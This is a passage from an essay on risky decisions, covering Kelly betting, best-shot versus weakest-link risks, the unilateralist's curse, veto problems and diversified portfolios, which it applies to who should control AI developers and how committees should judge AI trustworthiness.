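The case fits the theory, but it has another possible explanation. German officials also argued that time favoured their enemies and that Germany couldn't fight on after 1917 with any prospect of success. Someone who cared only about Germany winning the war might have gambled for that reason. Goemans and Fey say models like theirs are very hard to test statistically, because researchers would need detailed information about what leaders expected and wanted. They claim only to show that the process operated in one important case.

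### A famous gamble that worked

Defenders of desperate gambles sometimes tell a story about Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx. After failing to raise money in the company's early days, he supposedly took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company going for another week.

The usual source is a memoir by Roger Frock, an early FedEx executive. Frock writes that Smith told him losing the $5,000 would have made no difference, because the company couldn't have flown its planes without fuel anyway.

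Even if FedEx's founder did turn the company's $5,000 into $24,000 at blackjack, his success is weak evidence about whether other people should copy him. In a fair game, no way of betting gives more than about a 21% chance of winning that much, and blackjack usually favours the casino slightly. If five founders tried it, about four would probably lose the money, and few people would tell stories about them. Losing could also have hurt FedEx's creditors, who would have had a claim on the $5,000 if the company had gone bankrupt.

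### When there will be another round

A gamble can also make it impossible to try again. The conservator could freeze the chronicle and wait for a better treatment. If there is a 40% chance that somebody will develop one, and it would save the whole text 60% of the time, freezing has an average score of 24. That is higher than the score for either slow drying or the solvent, assuming that freezing does no further damage.

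In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for deciding how much to stake when there will be many more bets. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds, with a chance p of winning each time. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run, her money grows at an average logarithmic rate per bet of

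p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. If she wins 60% of the time, she should stake 20% of her money on each bet. The table shows what happens to each dollar over ten bets.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Result after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.48 | $1.22 |
| 40% | $2.16 | $0.98 |
| 100% | $6.19 | $0 |

A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten bets ends with the most money on average, but all of that average comes from the 0.6% chance that she wins all ten. Otherwise she ends with nothing. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler never stakes everything on a bet she might lose, because no later win could make up for the loss.

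Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AGI with a 51% chance of doubling the population, with no loss in quality of life, and a 49% chance of killing everyone. The expected population would rise by 2%. After ten such gambles, it would rise by about 22%, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be about 0.12%. Kelly's rule would allow humanity to stake 2% of what it has, but launching the AGI would stake everything.

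Kelly's rule gives less guidance for a single bet, because its main advantage appears over many rounds. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything on one favourable bet. One who cares equally about each doubling of her money should still follow the rule, because she counts losing everything as infinitely bad. But if she might lose everything even by doing nothing, this way of valuing results can't rank her options, because they are all infinitely bad on average.

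Smith could have argued that he had no reason to save the $5,000 for later, because it wouldn't have bought the fuel, and without fuel the company might have had to close. The argument would have been weaker if the supplier had been willing to accept $5,000 and wait another week for the rest.

Some people have very little left to lose. Suppose a patient has four weeks to live, no other treatment could help her, and an experimental drug might give her ten more years. Even if failure would kill her immediately, taking the drug would raise her life expectancy if it had more than about a 0.8% chance of working. She won't get another chance, and if she pays for the drug herself and understands the risk, she isn't imposing the expense or the risk on somebody who never agreed to it.

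Her four weeks may still matter a great deal to her. If she values each week at home with her family as much as five weeks of the extra ten years, the drug needs almost a 4% chance of working to be worth taking. Her doctor can estimate that chance, but can't decide for her how much the four weeks are worth.

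## When many people take risks at once

A patient deciding whether to take an experimental drug only has to consider what it might do for her. If ten laboratories are each testing a drug, patients waiting for a cure need only one to succeed, and it hardly matters how badly the other nine fail. But if the work involves a dangerous virus, people who live near the laboratories may care more about the worst failure, because one leak could start an epidemic however careful the other nine are. So advice that is sound for one laboratory can be wrong when all ten follow it.

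### The best result and the worst

The economist Jack Hirshleifer named these two situations in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which discusses public goods, which people can benefit from whether or not they helped to provide them. Under his best-shot rule, the community gets as much of the good as its most successful member provides, and under his weakest-link rule, it gets only as much as its least successful member provides. The best-shot rule tends to apply when anybody's effort might win one hugely important prize, such as a cure. The weakest-link rule tends to apply when each person can limit what everyone else achieves, as when ten laboratories have to keep a virus contained.

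Suppose each laboratory's result is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of the ten results will average about 1.54 and the worst about −1.54. (The newspaper's ten worthless plans gave the same 1.54, but here the best drug really is better.) If every laboratory switches to methods with three times the standard deviation, the best result will average about 4.6 and the worst about −4.6.

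Now suppose the riskier methods also lower each laboratory's average result by 3 points. A laboratory that cares about its own average should not switch. But if all ten switch, the best of their results will average about 1.6, so patients will be slightly better off.

The same changes in average and spread can do harm in containment, where the worst laboratory matters most. New safety procedures might raise each laboratory's average score by 3 points but triple the spread, perhaps because some staff find them confusing. Every laboratory would expect to become safer, yet the lowest of the ten scores would average about −1.6, slightly lower than before.

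In some cases only the total matters. If ten factories make the same vaccine, for example, a wider spread in their output does not change the number of doses people can expect.

The two rules also affect how hard people try. Hirshleifer argues that communities are especially likely to provide too little of a best-shot good, and that the problem is much milder for weakest-link goods. Someone who expects another laboratory to find the cure has little reason to fund a search, but someone whose carelessness could undo everybody else's work has good reason to be careful. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly confirmed this difference. Hirshleifer thinks this pattern also explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on everyone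 doing their duty.

### Attempts that fail together

More attempts help most when they don't all depend on the same thing. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of the disease, which has a 10% chance of being right, and each laboratory has an even, independent chance of success if the theory is right. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%. Two laboratories alone would have a 7.5% chance, so the other eight add only about 2.5 percentage points.

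Correlation also lowers the expected best result when results follow a bell curve. With ten independent results, the expected best is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. It falls to about 1.09 if each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.49 if the correlation is 0.9.

Correlation can help when one failure is enough to cause harm. If each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of leaking the virus, there is a 40% chance of at least one leak. If leaks can come only from an air filter design that the laboratories share, and the shared cause works as it did in the cure example, the chance of at least one leak is only about 10%. But several laboratories may then leak at once, which matters if several leaks would be worse than one.

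### The most optimistic judge

A group can also get into trouble when its members are careful and want the same thing. Suppose five farmers in a valley are losing crops to a weed, and any of them could import a beetle that might eat it. The beetle would actually do more harm than good, so its true value is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the weed alone. The farmers can only estimate this value, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. (The valley is imaginary.)

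Each farmer has about a 16% chance of wrongly giving the beetle a positive score. It takes only one farmer to release the beetle, and the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. With ten farmers the chance would be 82%, and with twenty it would be 97%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act for everybody, the member with the most favourable view of the plan decides whether it goes ahead. One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

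Armstrong (2016) introduces his *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with a similar problem at auctions. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if a farmer finds that the other four could have released the beetle and chose not to, their choice is some evidence that releasing it would be a mistake.

Desperate plans are especially vulnerable because people's estimates of them tend to be poor. The chance that at least one farmer would release the beetle would be 11% if the typical error in the farmers' estimates were 0.5, but 90% if it were 3.

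The curse still applies when the outlook is bleak. The farmers may all expect to lose their farms to the weed, but the beetle's score of −1 means it would leave them even worse off. They could ignore the curse only if nothing they did could make things worse. A developer considering a pivotal act would face the same problem if several other groups could carry out the same act.

### How to protect a group from its optimists

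Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this. People can share their information and reasoning before deciding, adjust their own estimates to allow for the curse, or keep their estimates but let the group decide.

The table shows how well different rules would work for the five farmers and for a similar group considering a plan with a true value of +1.

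| Rule | Harmful plan goes ahead | Good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Anyone can act if their own score is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts if its average score is above 0 | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone can block the plan | Nearly 0% | 42% |

Averaging the scores works best here because the errors are independent and everyone is honest. In practice, sharing information takes time and may not produce agreement. Sharing information can also be dangerous if people disagree about whether to publish something, such as how to make a biological weapon.

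A farmer who can't contact the others can still set a higher standard for acting. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that people should act only if their own score is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. Smith and Winkler's correction for overrated plans isn't enough by itself, because four other farmers could also have overrated the beetle. If plans of this kind average zero, and their true values vary as much as the farmers' errors, the correction halves each score, so a farmer who scored the beetle at 0.4 would lower that to 0.2 and still release it.

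Letting the group decide doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule giving the decision to the tallest member would remove the group's bias towards acting, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it. They prefer existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict how it would have gone. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines for the research.

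Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should take part in a vote. If only the people able to carry out a plan can vote, the result may favour the plan, because people who thought it was a bad idea may have chosen not to develop that ability. The millions of people the plan would affect may also have a claim to vote.

They also discuss the historical objection that many people now admire individuals who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's admission that following its principle throughout history might not have made things better.

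Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes more easily than failures. They also suggest that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse could have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Neither reply shows that individuals act alone too often today, though the historical examples don't show the opposite either, because nobody has counted the failures. The argument against acting alone is strongest for plans like the beetle, where a mistake would be hard to undo.

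### When anyone can say no

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides. Five people who each have an 84% chance of recognising a good plan will all approve it only 42% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Vetoes often reflect national interests, but some may come from an honest mistake about what would be best for everyone. One mistaken party can also block a treaty that needs every signatory's approval, and could have blocked the dam repair in the earlier example when it needed five crews. People should therefore be less ready to refuse when they would be the only one refusing, just as they should be less ready to act alone.

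The two problems can occur together. Suppose five countries want to stop using a dangerous technology. Any one of them can undermine the ban by continuing to use it, so the country that views the technology most favourably decides whether everyone is exposed to it. If each country follows its own judgement, there will be too little restraint and too much use of the technology, even if all five want what is best for the world.

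### Who should control an AI developer?

The argument in the comments on Zvi's newsletter in autumn 2025 depended on whether AI development is more like looking for a cure or containing a virus. Radford Neal defended control by one person, arguing that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI presumably don't want to die and so might change course in a crisis, whereas there might be nobody in a corporate bureaucracy who could.

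Another commenter thought individual control would make developers' policies vary more, and saw this as a reason to prefer more diffuse control. One developer can push the whole field forward by releasing a model, but it can't make the whole field pause. The commenter also judged that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, were worse on safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six companies are too few to show that individual control caused the difference. The commenter suggested that unusually big risk-takers might be more likely to end up in control of a company.

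Neal agreed that individual control increases variance, but thought this was an advantage if the default outcome was disaster.

Suppose that under diffuse control, five developers would all behave in much the same way, and humanity would have a 10% chance of survival. Under individual control, each developer is equally likely to be very careful or reckless, independently of the others. If one careful developer can protect everyone, humanity's chance rises to 97%, because only one of the five has to be careful. If one reckless developer can destroy everyone, the chance falls to 3%, because all five have to be careful. (These numbers are chosen for simplicity rather than realism.)

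Neal's argument works in the best-shot case but fails in the weakest-link case, although both cases start with the same poor default outcome and add the same variance. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a careful developer can protect the world from a reckless one. The default outcome still matters, since individual control would be better even in the weakest-link case if diffuse control gave humanity only a 2% chance. But with ten developers instead of five, the chance that all of them are careful is only 0.1%, and individual control would again be worse.

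Neal asked whether developers' ability to do more harm than good itself made the default outcome bad. The other commenter guessed that it did, but still thought individual control would be worse. This is a good answer, because if disaster is likely when the most reckless developer decides the result, making developers differ more will probably produce an even more reckless one. Someone who was pessimistic because no developer had tried a promising safety method would have a better reason to want developers to differ.

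The commenter also said that if careful and reckless actions had equally large effects, the two kinds of control would carry the same risk. That is true if the actions lower and raise the risk by equal amounts. But if they raise and lower the log odds of survival by equal amounts, and humanity will probably not survive, Neal is right that more variance improves the average chance.

A third participant, StanislavKrym, illustrated a problem with diffuse control by imagining a committee deciding whether to slow down after finding inconclusive evidence that an AI can't be trusted. If slowing down is the right decision but each member is less than 50% likely to vote for it, a larger committee is less likely to decide correctly. For example, if one person deciding alone would slow down 40% of the time, a majority of nine such people voting independently would choose to slow down only 27% of the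 time.

StanislavKrym suggested letting any member refuse to trust an AI. At least one of the nine would then object 99% of the time. The drawback, given in the last row of the table, is that members might also object to a safe AI. If each had a 20% chance of doing so, the committee would approve a safe AI only 13% of the time. This might be acceptable if the committee could keep testing the AI and vote again, but not if a competitor released a dangerous one in the meantime.

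### A hundred people playing to their outs

A commenter on Ladish's post raised a related difficulty, that the advice to play to one's outs doesn't scale. A card player makes all the decisions for one hand, so she can choose an out and plan everything else around it. But the commenter expected that a hundred people following the advice without shared leadership would do a lot of unrelated things that often worked against each other.

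Another reader explained that a plan relying on an unlikely assumption tends to damage other opportunities if the assumption is false, so the situation is worse when different people commit to different plans of this kind. A third warned that a clever campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI would undermine the campaigner's own side. It could, for instance, make the company's staff less willing to listen to people trying to persuade them.

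Suppose four groups each have a plan with a 5% chance of success. If the plans are independent and don't interfere with each other, the chance that at least one works is about 19%. But if each plan halves the chances of each of the others, every plan has a 0.6% chance, and the chance that at least one works is about 2.5%. The groups would do better to choose one plan at random and drop the other three. Trying all four is better than trying one only if each plan reduces the chances of each of the others by less than about 37%.

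This objection applies more to drastic plans than to Ladish's work on things an out might require. If one group trains researchers and another improves tests for dangerous behaviour, they are unlikely to hurt each other's chances, though they might duplicate work unless they talk to each other.

### Many small bets

A group can also deliberately spread its efforts across several approaches. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on efforts to make AI go well, compares the problem to poker. According to the essay, a strong professional's advantage over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and it takes roughly 100,000 hands to distinguish that advantage from luck. Powerful AI will arrive only once, so people can't tell from recent successes or failures which approach is best.

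The essay recommends a varied portfolio of bets, including some that look unpromising. It compares people who all respond to the latest surprise with small children who all chase the ball in a football game. An early-stage investor instead backs many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to succeed enormously.

People who can't tell which ideas are good can't be sure that strange ideas are undervalued either, but they can still benefit from trying a variety. Ten approaches based on different theories are like the ten independent laboratories with a 40% chance of finding a cure, while ten based on one theory are more like the laboratories with a 10% chance. Spreading money too thinly can cancel this advantage, because ten clinical trials, each too small to detect a cure, may be less useful than one large trial.

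Investors can lose only what they put in, but other risky projects can harm many more people. Suppose that each of ten independent projects has a 5% chance of solving a problem for everyone and a 1% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The chance of at least one solution is 40%, but the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. If people could catch and undo nine out of ten of these disasters, the chance of a lasting one would fall to about 1%.

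So a portfolio is much safer if people can reverse its bets. The damage each bet could do also needs to be small, and this may have little to do with the bet's cost. For example, importing a few beetles is cheap but could ruin a valley.

The essay praises investment funds that commit for ten years and don't move their money in response to unreliable early results. That patience makes sense when a project is merely slow, but evidence of harm is a reason to stop. One farmer could keep the beetles in a sealed greenhouse for a summer, with the weed and some of the valley's crops. If the beetles ate the crops, the farmer could destroy them. If they ate only the weed, all five farmers could review the results before anyone released the beetles.
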